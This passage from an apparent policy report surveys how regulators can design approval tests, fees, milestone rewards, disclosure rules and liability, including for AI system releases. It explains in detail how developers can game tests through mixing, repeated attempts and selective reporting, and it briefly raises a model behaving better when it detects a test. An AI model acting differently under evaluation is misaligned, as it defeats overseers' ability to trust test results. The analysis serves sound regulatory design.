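Suppose the regulator tests the service with one question, equally likely to come from either group, and charges a fee of $10 million. Under any licence, the mixed service's average earnings are halfway between Model A's and Model B's. If neither model can earn more than $10 million on average, the mixed service can't either. Nor can an honest developer whose single model is 70% accurate for both groups, because its test results have the same probabilities as the mixed service's. So any licence generous enough for that developer to profit would also make Model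 A or Model B profitable.

This reasoning proves one direction of the theorem, and Singh and colleagues prove the other with a standard result in geometry. If the set of failing distributions contains all its own mixtures and its boundary, a flat surface can separate it from any sound distribution. The regulator can turn that surface into a licence under which the sound product has an expected profit and no failing product does.

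The two-group rule is easier to enforce with a longer test. Suppose the regulator asks 200 independent questions from each group and requires at least 132 correct answers in each. A service that is 70% accurate for both groups will pass about 82% of the time. Model A and Model B will almost never pass, and a model that is exactly 60% accurate for one group will pass at most about 5% of the time. The theorem's limit applies to whatever the regulator treats as one piece of evidence, so it is most restrictive when the regulator has very few results or rewards each answer separately. The licences that Singh and colleagues construct for repeated tests cover only requirements that already satisfy the theorem's condition.

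They regard mixing as a way to bypass the rule, since neither model has improved, but users may still be better off. Either model alone would give one group correct answers only half the time, while the mixture gives both groups correct answers 70% of the time. If the regulator cares about the service users receive, it may be happy to approve the mixture. If it wants every model to work well for both groups, the rule has to require that, and the regulator needs a way to test the models separately.

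### Checklists and stricter rules

Checklists tend to have the same flaw because a product fails if it misses any one item. Two products that miss different items can pass when mixed, because mixing lowers the rate of each failure. Suppose a rule limits each of two injuries to fewer than one user in 10,000. One product causes only the first injury and another causes only the second, each in one user in 6,000. If the developer gives each customer one of the two products at random, each injury affects one user in 12,000 and the combination passes, even though one user in 6,000 is still injured. Limiting the total injury rate, with more serious injuries given more weight, would avoid this.

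The regulator can also keep the checklist and treat every mixture of failing products as failing. This keeps failing products out but can exclude many sound ones. Under the two-group rule, models scoring 100/60 and 60/100 both fail, and an equal mixture scores 80/80. To exclude all such mixtures, the regulator would have to require an average above 80% across the two groups. A model scoring 79/79 would then fail, although it is 19 points above the original limit for both groups. Half of the score combinations that meet the original rule would fail the new one. If the regulator could be sure that no model scored above 90% for either group, an average above 75% would be enough.

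Singh and colleagues also suggest replacing the rule with a weighted average of the groups' scores. Requiring an average above 60% would satisfy the theorem and admit the 79/79 model, but it would also admit Model A, which is right only half the time for one group.

### Experiments on spurious features and fairness

In their first experiment, Singh and colleagues simulate three banned products with the same three possible results. Each product produces a different one of these results 30% of the time and the other two 35% of the time each. A developer mixes the products equally, so each result appears a third of the time. A regulator that compares the evidence with each banned product separately grants a licence, because the mixture differs from all three. A regulator that also bans mixtures of the products keeps the developer out.

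The second experiment uses Waterbirds, a set of images that researchers made by pasting birds onto different backgrounds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water, so a model can do well by recognising the background instead of the bird. The background is a spurious feature, meaning that it helps in training but has nothing to do with what the model should identify. Singh and colleagues train one model in the ordinary way and another with a method that focuses on the group of images where the model does worst. They classify the ordinary model, a random guesser and every mixture of the two as failing.

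The fee is 15 units and the most a licence can pay is 250. After 300 images used to set up the comparison, the second model's licence grows to the full 250, while the ordinary model's licence never recovers the fee. Almost all of the second model's advantage comes from the hard images, such as waterbirds on land. The experiment shows that the licence can work when the regulator knows what a failing model looks like. But Singh and colleagues built the failing set from an ordinarily trained model, the same kind they then tested, and did not check whether the licence would also exclude a model that relied on backgrounds in a different way.

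Their fairness experiment simulates a model that makes yes-or-no decisions about two groups, and requires the groups' approval rates to differ by less than 60 percentage points. The regulator does not have to describe every unfair model. This requirement also has the mixture flaw, because mixing a model that favours one group by 60 points with one that favours the other by 60 points can produce no gap. The licence therefore depends on pairs of people, one from each group. It grows when both receive the same decision and shrinks when they don't, and the developer can expect it to grow only if fewer than 60% of pairs receive different decisions.

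Averaged over 30 runs, developers of compliant models begin to take part when the gap between the two groups' approval rates falls to about 45 points. A developer whose model has a 50-point gap may stay out, even though the model meets the requirement. In the simulation, the model approves 10% of one group, so with a 50-point gap it approves 60% of the other. The decisions differ in 58% of pairs, which leaves the developer very little to gain.

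A 60-point limit is also very loose for a fairness rule, and the method would work much worse with a strict one. A model that approved 10% of each group would be perfectly fair by this measure, but its decisions would still differ in 18% of random pairs, so it would fail the licence test if the limit were 10 points.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that developers know their evidence distributions exactly and apply whenever they expect any profit. As with the C/R rule, mistaken developers may still submit failing products, and risk-averse ones may hold back sound products, especially when the best available licence barely covers the fee. Singh and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, and also that developers may coordinate with one another and that high fees could favour large companies.

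They also assume black-box testing, in which the regulator sees the model's outputs but not its internal workings or training. The guarantee covers the distribution of evidence during the test, so the results may not describe what users receive if the model behaves better when it detects a test, or if the developer replaces it after approval. A regulator with access to the individual models could test Model A and Model B separately and reject both, without inferring from the combined answers whether the developer had mixed them.

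## Handling staged evidence, repeated attempts and selective reporting

Most of the rules so far assume one test with one result. In practice, developers learn about a product gradually, using early results to decide whether more testing is worth the money. They may also test again after a failure, or show the regulator only their best results. These practices affect how often products that should fail are approved and how much a developer has to spend to seek approval.

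### When to stop testing

In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how a single decision-maker should gather costly evidence. The decision-maker uses two thresholds for the probability that the product is sound, approving it if the probability rises to the upper threshold, giving up if it falls to the lower one, and testing further while it lies between them.

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) splits Wald's decision-maker into a developer, who pays for the testing and decides when to give up, and a regulator, who decides whether to approve. Neither knows at the start whether the product is sound, and both see every result. The regulator gets the evidence for free, so it tends to want more than the developer will pay for. But a higher standard makes approval less likely, which leads the developer to give up sooner.

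Suppose a product is 30% likely to be sound, and approving a failing product does as much harm as approving a sound one does good. The regulator then breaks even by approving at 50%. Approval is worth $100 million to the developer, and testing is expensive enough that a developer aiming for 50% gives up when the probability falls to 10%. If delay costs nothing, the model gives these results:

| Probability at which the regulator approves | Probability at which the developer gives up | Sound products approved | Failing products approved |
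|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 83% | 36% |
| 70% | 17% | 58% | 11% |
| 80% | 22% | 38% | 4% |
| 90% | never starts | none | none |

A regulator that cares only about patients would choose a standard of about 70%. At 50%, half of the approved products fail, so the good and the harm cancel out, and at 90%, developers don't test anything.

The outcome depends on who can commit to what. Henry and Ottaviani compare three arrangements:

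- Under developer control, the developer tests for as long as it likes and then makes a single take-it-or-leave-it request. The other side can only accept or refuse, so it accepts anything that reaches 50%, and the developer stops testing there.
- Without commitment, the regulator can always ask for more evidence. In the example it would never be satisfied, because waiting costs it nothing, and the developer would foresee this and not start. Henry and Ottaviani include a cost of delay, so their regulator does eventually approve, but at a stricter standard than it would have chosen in advance.
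- With commitment, the regulator announces a standard, such as 70%, and keeps to it. Both sides do at least as well as they would without commitment.

Here the regulator needs commitment to approve sooner than it would like, whereas in the screening models it needed commitment to refuse products it believed were sound. Henry and Ottaviani match the three arrangements to American history. In the early twentieth century, doctors could decline to endorse a drug but could not demand more research. The 1938 law led to a regulator that could ask for more research, and the 1962 amendments led to one that set standards in advance.

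If testing and delay cost nothing, commitment is ideal, because the developer tests until the truth is clear. But Henry and Ottaviani prove that developer control produces the largest total benefit once testing is expensive enough. One reason is that higher costs reduce approvals more under a strict standard. If testing in the example cost twice as much, the share of products approved would fall from 25% to 8% under the 70% standard, but only from 50% to 42% under the 50% standard. The other reason is that a regulator acting for patients ignores the developer's profit and the cost of the tests it asks for.

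The result depends on counting that profit. Patients in the example gain nothing on average under developer control, because the developer stops testing at the point where approval and refusal are equally good for them. The developer expects to make $34.8 million per product, compared with $9.5 million under the 70% standard. If approving a sound product is worth $200 million to patients, the total benefit is $34.8 million under developer control and $29.6 million under the 70% standard. If it is worth $1 billion, the total is still $34.8 million under developer control but rises to $110 million under the 70% standard. The argument for developer control is therefore weak when a regulator's main task is to prevent harm. It is weaker still when the harm falls on third parties, because the doctors and patients who accept or refuse the product are not the people injured.

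Henry and Ottaviani also consider a regulator that takes the cost of testing into account. If the product's price is high, the developer may test more than is worthwhile for society, and the regulator should set a stricter standard to discourage the extra testing. If the product is very unpromising, the regulator should block testing altogether. The FDA has a similar power, since companies need its permission before they test a drug on people. Henry and Ottaviani cite figures showing that the agency put 8.9% of 1,410 applications for this permission on hold in 2013 and later allowed about half of those to proceed.

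### Lowering the standard after poor results

Under the 70% standard, the developer abandons three products in four when their probability of being sound falls to 17%. McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, shows that the regulator can do better at this point by lowering its standard just enough to keep the developer testing. If the results reach a new low, the regulator lowers the standard again. It never raises the standard, and it rejects the product when lowering the standard further is no longer worthwhile.

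Suppose the regulator in the example lowers its standard once, from 70% to 60%. About six more of every 100 products that developers start testing will win approval, roughly 3.5 of them sound and 2.3 failing. Patients still gain on balance, because 60% is above the break-even point.

McClellan argues that regulators already lower the overall standard of evidence, in effect, when they allow a second trial after a failure. Suppose a drug needs 3 points of evidence to pass its first trial but fails with a score of −2. If the second trial also requires a gain of 3 points, the drug can pass with a combined score of 1 instead of 3. McClellan also cites the FDA's 2018 proposal, made after many failed Alzheimer's trials, to drop one of its criteria for success in such trials, though that change applied to a whole field rather than to one drug.

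The obvious objection to lowering the standard is that the regulator will approve more failing products. In the example, 40% of the products approved under the lower standard are failing, compared with 30% of those approved under the original one. The share of sound products that win approval rises from 58% to 70%, but the share of failing ones rises too, from 11% to 14%. McClellan accepts this and predicts more errors among products that took a long time to win approval. The regulator can concede less when approving a failing product does more harm. If that harm were 19 times the good done by approving a sound product, the regulator would have to be 95% sure that a product was sound just to break even, and could hardly lower its standard at all.

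Private information makes concessions harder to manage because doubtful developers will claim to be confident if that gets them an easier standard, as with the choice of tests described earlier. In McClellan's solution, developers that say they are confident start on a fast track with a low standard, but if their results fall to a set point, they leave the fast track and the standard jumps up. Doubtful developers think this is more likely than confident ones do, so the fast track is less attractive to them. The FDA's fast-track and accelerated approval programmes similarly offer an easier route from which the agency can remove a drug.

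To keep doubtful developers honest, the regulator must also make the ordinary route attractive enough. McClellan notes that this can mean approving some of their products when the regulator expects them to do more harm than good. A safety regulator would find it hard to promise this, and even harder to follow through.

### When repeated attempts pay

A failing product with a 5% chance of passing one test has about a 23% chance of passing at least one of five. Whether this defeats the C/R rule depends on what the extra attempts cost. Take the $10 million trial from earlier, with approval worth $100 million, and suppose the developer stops as soon as it passes:

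| | Every attempt costs $10 million | Repeats cost $0.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing within five attempts | 23% | 23% |
| Expected reward | $22.6 million | $22.6 million |
| Expected cost | $45.2 million | $11.8 million |
| Expected profit from bluffing | −$22.6 million | +$10.9 million |

At full price, each attempt loses $5 million on average, so more attempts increase the expected loss. But once the developer has paid for the first attempt, a repeat is worth making if it costs less than $5 million. If the developer can try as often as it likes, bluffing is profitable even after counting the full price of the first attempt, provided repeats cost less than about $4.7 million each.

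A ban on repeats would solve this problem but would also make sound products less likely to pass. A sound product with an 80% chance of passing one test has a 96% chance of passing at least one of two. The regulator can instead charge for each attempt, or set one false-pass rate for the whole series. If repeats are free and the developer may make five attempts, a 2% false-pass rate for each attempt keeps the overall rate just below C/R, which is 10% in this example.

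### Correcting for several claims

Statisticians have long debated how much stricter a test should be when a study makes several claims. Viviano and colleagues answer the question with the cost of the research. If every claim is worth the same to the developer, their threshold for each one is:

cost of the whole study / (number of claims × value of each claim)

If the study costs the same however many claims it tests, this gives the Bonferroni correction, a standard method that divides the threshold by the number of claims. Drug trials need a smaller correction because only part of their cost is fixed. With the cost estimates described earlier and the usual number of patients for each claim, the thresholds are:

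| Number of claims | Starting from 2.5% | Starting from 5% | Starting from 15% | Conventional correction from 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 5% | 15% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 2.6% | 7.8% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 2.1% | 6.4% | 0.5% |
| 9 | 0.9% | 1.8% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| No limit | 0.7% | 1.4% | 4.2% | 0% |

The conventional correction in the last column keeps the chance of any false success at 2.5%, so with enough claims it makes every one impossible to prove. The thresholds based on costs level off because the developer has to pay for more patients with each extra claim. For two claims, the 1.6% threshold would fall to 1.2% with half the usual number of patients per claim and rise to 2.3% with twice the usual number.

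The same method gives almost the full Bonferroni correction when extra tests are cheap. Viviano and colleagues examined funding proposals for experiments in development economics and found that experiments with twice as many treatments cost only about 10% to 16% more.

Repeated attempts at a single approval differ from multiple claims because a second success doesn't open any more of the market. Viviano and colleagues also consider a developer that needs only one success. The regulator should then limit the chance of at least one false success to the study's total cost divided by the reward, which is the C/R rule applied to the whole series of attempts.

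Under their approach, a correction across separate studies makes sense only when the studies share costs. But a rule based on the number of claims in each study gives developers a reason to present one experiment as several, so that each appears to have its own fixed costs. A regulator could catch some of these cases by matching the chemical formulas of the drugs. Viviano and colleagues expect such splitting to be harder to spot when a developer tests different compounds on the same group of patients.

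### Rewards at milestones

If a developer can check its results after every patient, an ordinary p-value gives little protection. A developer whose product is exactly at the limit could keep adding patients until the p-value fell below 5%, and would eventually succeed if it could continue indefinitely. Chugg and colleagues design contracts that deter bluffing no matter when the developer stops. They measure the evidence with an e-process, a running version of the e-value. For a failing product, its average is at most 1 under any stopping rule the developer uses.

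In one of their contracts, the developer pays C to enter and receives a reward each time the evidence first reaches a milestone. A result called Ville's inequality says that the evidence for a failing product has at most a 1/a chance of ever reaching level a. A reward of r at level a is therefore worth at most r/a to a developer that is bluffing. Bluffing is unprofitable if these amounts add up to no more than C. For an entry cost of $10 million, the regulator could offer:

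| Evidence level | Additional market access | Highest chance for a failing product | Highest expected reward from bluffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $100 million | 5% | $5 million |
| 100 | $500 million | 1% | $5 million |

The two milestones use up the $10 million budget exactly. A sound product can earn the full $600 million. For a drug that improves outcomes by a fifth of a standard deviation, the evidence would typically reach 20 after about 150 participants and 100 after about 230.

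The rewards must be this small because the developer keeps the first one even if the evidence later weakens. Suppose the regulator offered $200 million at level 20 and another $800 million at level 100, making the total $10 million times the milestone reached. A bluffing developer could then expect up to $18 million, which is $8 million more than it paid. The regulator can safely offer $10 million times the evidence only if it pays once, based on the evidence at the end. A developer that continued after reaching 20 would then risk ending up with less than $200 million.

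The regulator can choose where to spend the budget. The whole budget would allow a $200 million reward at level 20 or a $1 billion reward at level 100, with no reward at any other level. Early rewards suit developers that cannot wait long for income. As with other forms of partial approval, the regulator has to subtract from the budget any profit from sales made before the first results.

The contract assumes that the developer pays the whole $10 million on entry and nothing after that. In a real trial, a developer can avoid much of the cost by stopping early. If a bluffing developer could leave after spending $4 million whenever the first results were poor, its average cost would be below $10 million and the milestones would be too generous. The regulator would have to base the budget on the costs that the developer cannot avoid, or charge an entry fee. Bates and his co-authors have a version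 of the contract that includes a cost for each stage, but it requires a fixed maximum number of stages.

### Conditional approval

Under conditional approval, a regulator allows sales on early evidence and requires the developer to keep testing. The milestone contract is one way to do this without attracting bluffers. Once the evidence reached level 20, the developer could sell to a limited group of patients until it had earned $100 million. At level 100, it could sell to everyone else.

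If conditional approval instead opens the whole $600 million market at once at level 20, a bluffing developer can expect to earn up to $30 million on an entry cost of $10 million. To deter it, the regulator would have to raise the requirement for conditional approval to level 60, which would remove some of the advantage of approving early.

A time limit can replace a profit limit. Suppose a drug earns $100 million a year after conditional approval at level 20, and the regulator will withdraw it if the follow-up trial fails. If that trial takes two years, a developer whose drug passed by luck will keep $200 million, which uses up the entire $10 million budget. If the trial takes three years, bluffing becomes profitable, and each further year of delay adds up to $5 million to its expected value. A conditional approval that expires on a fixed date is therefore safer than one that lasts until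 the developer finishes the trial.

The developer also needs a reason to finish the follow-up trial. In the milestone contract, good results are worth another $500 million. But a developer that already has the whole market gains little from good results and may lose all of it if they are bad, so it will want to delay the trial unless the regulator can penalize it.

Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, model approval and withdrawal together. The developer tests the product before introducing it, and people continue to learn about it while it is in use, perhaps at a different speed. The product is withdrawn once enough bad news accumulates. The prospect of withdrawal makes bluffing less attractive, because a failing product earns money for a shorter time. But this prospect deters bluffing only if use reveals the harm and the regulator then acts. Withdrawal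 also does nothing for people who have already been injured. If 50,000 people used a product during the conditional period and it seriously injured one in 10,000, about five would be injured before the regulator withdrew it.

### Selective reporting

Every calculation for staged testing assumes that the regulator sees all the results. A product that injures one user in 10,000 has a 74% chance of getting through a 3,000-person safety trial without an injury. Requiring two injury-free trials lowers its chance of passing to about 55%, but if the developer can run two trials and show only the better result, the chance rises to about 93%.

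Complete results are also useful when a developer makes repeated attempts. Suppose the regulator gives each run of a 5% test a score of 10.5 for a pass and 0.5 for a failure. An unsound product scores 1 on average, so the score is an e-value and the regulator can multiply the scores from independent runs. One pass and four failures give a combined score of about 0.66, which is no evidence in the product's favour, but a developer that reported only the pass would score 10.5. Four passes and one failure, a typical record for a sound product when the test has 80% power, give about 6,000.

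Registration before testing makes it harder to hide runs. US rules require developers to register most clinical trials that began after September 2007, and to state the treatment, the main outcomes, the planned number of participants and the design. The regulator then knows that a trial exists even if the developer never reports it, and the developer can't choose its measure of success afterwards. But registration helps less if it allows several measures of success. If a developer registers five independent outcomes and may claim success on any of them, a failing product again has a 23% chance of passing at a 5% threshold.

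Registration also misses tests that the rules do not cover. McClellan notes that companies do not register animal studies and that the FDA cannot observe them directly. Unregistered tests are most harmful when the official test reuses their materials. If each test recruits new patients, a lucky result in an earlier test does not make a drug that should fail more likely to pass the next one. But if the official test uses the same samples or questions, a developer can privately test many versions of its product and register only the test of a version it already knows will pass.

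A regulator can also require developers to report every run. Henry and Ottaviani note that their results would still hold if the developer saw the evidence privately, provided that it could prove what it found and the regulator could observe how long the testing lasted. A regulator that knows five trials took place and sees only one result can assume that the other four went badly, so the developer has a reason to disclose any that did not. Reporting fails when the regulator can't count the runs. A large clinical trial is hard to conceal because it involves hospitals, patients and invoices, but a quick laboratory or computer test may leave no record outside the company. Developers can also dispute what counts as a run, for example by calling a trial they stopped early a technical failure.

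If the regulator runs the tests itself, the developer can't hide the results. But if the regulator also pays for them, as with a grant covering the whole trial, a developer can submit a technology it privately doubts at no cost. McClellan finds that when developers have private information, a regulator can be better off if testing costs them more, because the expense discourages those who doubt their technology. A regulator that takes over testing should therefore charge a fee. With a 5% false-pass rate and a $100 million market, the fee would have to be at least $5 million per attempt.

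The developer still chooses what to submit. If it submits ten versions of a failing product, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one will pass about 40% of the time. The regulator has to either charge for every version or treat them all as attempts at the same approval. Either way, it needs a rule for how different a product must be to count as new, and developers will have an incentive to present small changes as large ones.

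## Using liability and disclosure so that developers look for harm

A developer can hide a bad test result, or avoid getting one by never running the test. Staying uninformed on purpose is called strategic ignorance. Most screening models leave it out because they assume that the developer already knows how good its product is. In practice, the developer often has to look for harm to find out, and it will look only if it is better off knowing.

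### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

Suppose a developer can test its product cheaply and its customers cannot. If the law lets the developer keep the results to itself, customers will be suspicious when it publishes nothing, because a developer with a good result would have advertised it. The developer then does better to test and publish. But if the law requires developers to publish whatever they find, customers can assume that a silent developer never tested, so the developer may choose not to test. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) write in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* that "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose".

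In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) study the same problem when testing costs money. Suppose a product costs nothing to make and has one million potential customers, who value it at anything from $0 to $100. It is equally likely to be harmless or to do each user $40 of harm. At the most profitable price in each case, the developer earns $25 million when customers know the product is harmless, $9 million when they know it is harmful, and $16 million when they know only the odds.

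With a duty to disclose, testing raises the developer's average profit from $16 million to $17 million, so the developer will pay at most $1 million for a test. Without the duty, a developer with a bad result can stay silent, and customers can't distinguish it from one that never tested. A test is then worth between $4.5 million and $8 million to the developer, depending on how many other developers test and therefore how suspicious customers are of silence. For customers and the developer together, the information is worth $1.5 million, because more people buy the harmless product and fewer buy the harmful one.

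| Cost of the test | Worth running for society? | With a duty to disclose | Without a duty to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | Yes | Developer tests | Developer tests |
| $1.2 million | Yes | Developer does not test | Developer tests |
| $4 million | No | Developer does not test | Developer tests |

The duty prevents a useful test in the second row and a wasteful one in the third. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better. Shavell puts more weight on the waste in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), and recommends mandatory disclosure for sellers, who otherwise have too much reason to investigate. Bar-Gill and Porat show in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (2017) that this recommendation depends on buyers and sellers being equally well informed before the investigation. If the seller starts out knowing more, as developers usually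 do, mandatory disclosure no longer produces the best outcome.

These arguments also rely on customers to penalize developers who disclose nothing. If a product injures people other than its customers, the customers may not care what a test would show, and the developer's incentive depends on the regulator. Suppose a product is worth $100 million to its developer and has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If the regulator allows untested products but bans any that a test shows to be dangerous, even a free test costs the developer $10 million on average. The same test is worth $90 million on average if the regulator refuses untested products.

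### What mandatory testing can cure

Polinsky and Shavell point out that a duty to disclose would do no damage if the government could perfectly control how much testing developers do. Approval regulation gives the government some of that control, but only over the tests it thinks to require. US rules require bicycle makers to test whether brakes work for a 150-pound rider, but not whether they work for a heavier one or how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test fire resistance, but not whether the smoke is poisonous.

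A mattress maker that suspects its mattresses give off poisonous smoke when they burn therefore still has a reason not to check, especially if it would have to report the result. The regulator can add a smoke test once it has thought of the problem, but it needs another way to give manufacturers a reason to look for harms it has not thought of.

Developers may also be free to choose how they test. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) studies sellers that start out uninformed and choose their own tests. It finds that simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate the market. Raising the standard for a certificate can give buyers better information and reduce spending on tests.

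Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its product does, however careful it was. This removes the problem with disclosure. Customers know the developer will compensate them, so they do not need the test results, and Polinsky and Shavell show that a duty to disclose then makes no difference. The developer still benefits from knowing how harmful the product is because it can set a better price. In the example, though, that knowledge is worth only $1 million to the developer, so it would still not run a test that costs $1.2 million.

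Under a negligence rule, a developer pays damages only if it took too little care. In one model, developers take the required care and never pay, so their incentives to test and disclose are the same as without liability.

### Adding a penalty to the C/R rule

Liability can also deter a developer that already knows its product is failing. Let p be the false-pass rate, D the penalty, and q the probability that someone discovers the failure after approval and makes the developer pay. The expected profit from bluffing becomes:

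p × (R − qD) − C

Bluffing therefore does not pay when:

qD ≥ R − C/p

In the example of the $10 million trial with a 5% false-pass rate and a $1 billion market, C/p is $200 million, so the expected penalty, qD, must be at least $800 million. If the developer has a 50% chance of paying the penalty, the penalty must be at least $1.6 billion.

The regulator can combine a smaller penalty with a stricter test. For the same trial and market, the possible combinations include:

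| Expected penalty | Highest false-pass rate that deters bluffing | Penalty needed if q is 50% | Penalty needed if q is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1% | None | None |
| $500 million | 2% | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| $800 million | 5% | $1.6 billion | $8 billion |
| $900 million | 10% | $1.8 billion | $9 billion |

Penalties are most useful when the test is weak. If a dangerous product has a 74% chance of passing a $50 million trial because its side effect is rare, and approval is worth $1 billion, the trial itself deters very little. The expected penalty if the product is approved must then be about $930 million to discourage the developer from seeking approval. But if a million people use the product and it seriously injures one in 10,000, there will be about 100 injuries for investigators to find. Whether they trace those injuries to the product depends on how common similar injuries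 are without it.

Very large penalties also put developers of sound products at risk, because courts make mistakes. Suppose courts penalise 10% of failing products and 2% of sound ones. An $8 billion penalty would deter bluffing at a 5% false-pass rate, but it would also cost the developer of an approved sound product $160 million on average.

### When the developer cannot pay

Under limited liability, shareholders usually do not have to cover penalties that their company cannot pay. A company whose only asset is the $1 billion it earned from its product can therefore lose at most $1 billion, whatever penalty the law prescribes. In the example, its expected penalty reaches $800 million only if q is at least 80%. A company with another $600 million in assets could pay the full $1.6 billion, so a q of 50% would be enough. If the company pays its profits out to shareholders before anyone discovers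 the harm, even a q of 100% may not deter it.

Getting a developer to look for harm takes a larger penalty than deterring a bluff. Suppose the developer has already won approval, has a product worth $1 billion, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous. With an expected penalty of $800 million for a dangerous product, the developer would still gain $200 million by selling one. It would therefore sell whatever it found, and has no reason to look. A search that would certainly reveal the danger pays only if it costs less than:

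probability of danger × (qD − R)

With an expected penalty of $1.5 billion, the developer would spend up to $50 million on the search. But if the developer can lose no more than the product earns, the expected penalty qD can never exceed the earnings R, and the developer will not search even if searching is free.

The result is worse if courts penalise only developers that knew about the danger. An uninformed developer then keeps the full $1 billion, while one that searches for harm loses $100 million on average, because it has a 10% chance of having to withdraw the product. A penalty meant to encourage searching should therefore depend on the harm, not on what the developer knew.

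### Liability and trial releases

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) ask how a government should combine liability with testing when a product harms people who did not buy it. In their model, a developer chooses how novel to make an AI system. More novel systems are more useful, but their harm to society is less predictable. The developer can release the system to everyone at once or first release it to a few users in a trial, which reveals how harmful the system is. After the trial, the developer decides whether to continue.

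An unregulated developer takes too many risks because it bears only a small part of the harm. Requiring approval keeps the most harmful systems off the market, but the developer still ignores most of the harm that approved systems may cause, so it makes its system too novel. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would choose the right level of novelty and run trial releases when they were worthwhile.

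This result doesn't hold when liability is limited. Suppose a system would bring in $100 million and has a 10% chance of doing $2 billion of harm. The expected harm is $200 million, so an immediate release would be a mistake. But a developer that can pay no more than its revenue expects to pay only $10 million, so it releases the system.

If the government requires a trial release, the developer finds out whether its system is dangerous before selling it widely. If it is, liability would take all the revenue, so the developer withdraws the system. The 2023 version therefore recommends mandatory trial releases and liability, and leaves the final decision to the developer. Some systems safe enough for immediate release will reach the public later than they should, but Guerreiro and colleagues expect this delay to do little harm because a trial is short compared with a system's useful life.

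The recommendation relies on a small trial revealing the harm exactly and on the developer always having to pay for it. If the developer had only a 50% chance of having to pay, it could sell a system it knew to be dangerous and keep $50 million on average. A small trial may also miss rare injuries.

### Why private beliefs defeat taxes on harm

The March 2025 version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* recommends a different approach, in which the regulator either permits immediate release or requires a limited trial release, then uses the trial's results to decide whether to permit wider release. The latest version (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) keeps this two-stage mechanism. Developers in the newer model no longer choose how novel to make their systems. They are more optimistic about the harm than the regulator is, and the regulator cannot observe how optimistic they are.

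Optimism weakens liability even when the developer can pay in full. In the example, a developer that believes the chance of $2 billion in harm is 2% rather than 10% expects to pay $40 million, so it releases the system. Multiplying the damages will not always help, because a developer that is certain its system is harmless expects to pay nothing at any multiple.

The regulator could instead tax the harm it expects. A charge of $200 million would stop the immediate release whatever the developer believed. But a tax is much less suited to controlling the size of a trial. A larger trial is more likely to reveal the harm but also exposes more people to it. An optimistic developer expects good results to lead to wide release, so it wants a larger trial than the regulator does.

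Suppose a trial needs one million users to be certain of producing useful information, and a trial with 250,000 users has a 50% chance. The system would eventually have 100 million users. If the regulator values the information, per eventual user, at 1% of the net harm from each trial user, the model's formula gives an ideal trial of 250,000 people. A developer that values the information at 2% would want a trial of one million.

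To correct this with a tax, the regulator would have to know what the developer believes. It cannot ask, because the tax is lower for pessimists and every developer would claim to be pessimistic. With a single tax for all developers, some trials will be too large and others too small.

A limit of 250,000 users avoids the problem because every developer in the model wants a trial at least that large. They all choose the maximum, so the regulator does not need to know their beliefs. Guerreiro and colleagues note that a tax could do the same if it confiscated the revenue from any trial of the wrong size, but such a tax is in effect a limit.

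The newer model also assumes that some doubt remains after the trial, which makes capped liability less effective. Suppose the results leave a 6% chance of $2 billion in harm. The expected harm is $120 million, more than the system's $100 million in revenue, so the regulator should forbid wider release. But a developer whose liability is capped at its revenue expects to pay only $6 million, so it would go ahead. This could not happen in the 2023 model, because the trial removed all doubt.

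Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome of the two-stage mechanism by the regulator's beliefs, so if the regulator is too pessimistic, the mechanism will enforce that mistake. The second stage is useful only if the developer can withdraw the system. When release is irreversible, Guerreiro and colleagues recommend permitting systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and forbidding the rest.

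Developers sometimes choose a trial release themselves. Guerreiro and colleagues cite the AI company Anthropic, which gave a restricted group access to Claude Mythos in April 2026 to learn about its risks. In their model, a developer runs a trial when it is worried enough about its own share of the harm, but the trial will usually be larger than the regulator would like.

### Combining approval, withdrawal and liability

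Liability can also be too strong. Henry and colleagues' model of approval, withdrawal and liability starts from the fact that a developer rarely collects the whole benefit of a good product. Suppose a good product is worth $500 million to society, of which the developer earns $100 million. A bad product also earns the developer $100 million but leaves society $500 million worse off.

If liability made the developer bear that entire $500 million loss, it would sell the product only if the chance of its being bad were below about 17%, even though society would gain from the product at any chance below 50%. Reducing the liability so that the developer loses only $100 million on a bad product would raise its threshold to 50%. But the developer would then have only a fifth of society's stake in either outcome, so information would be worth less to it than to society. It would give up on testing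 too early and introduce products with too little evidence.

A rule requiring a developer to withdraw its product affects testing differently from liability, even if both take the product off the market at the same point. Liability reduces profit while the product is on sale, which gives the developer less reason to test. Under a withdrawal rule, a developer that can test cheaply will wait for stronger evidence before launching, because this makes an early withdrawal less likely.

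The best combination depends on how much a good product benefits people other than its developer. When this outside benefit is small, Henry and colleagues recommend setting the approval and withdrawal standards at the level that would be best for society and adding liability to reduce testing. Without liability, developers test unpromising products for too long, because they profit from approval even if the product is bad. When the outside benefit is large, the regulator should drop liability and relax both standards to encourage more testing. Henry and colleagues give the example of COVID-19 vaccines, whose makers several governments promised to protect from legal claims.

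The same reasoning applies to whether approval should shield a developer from lawsuits. Henry and colleagues support a shield only when the outside benefit is large, and they place drugs in that category. The US Supreme Court, by contrast, protected the maker of an approved medical device in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) but refused the same protection to a drug company in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009).

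### When good regulation discourages the search for harm

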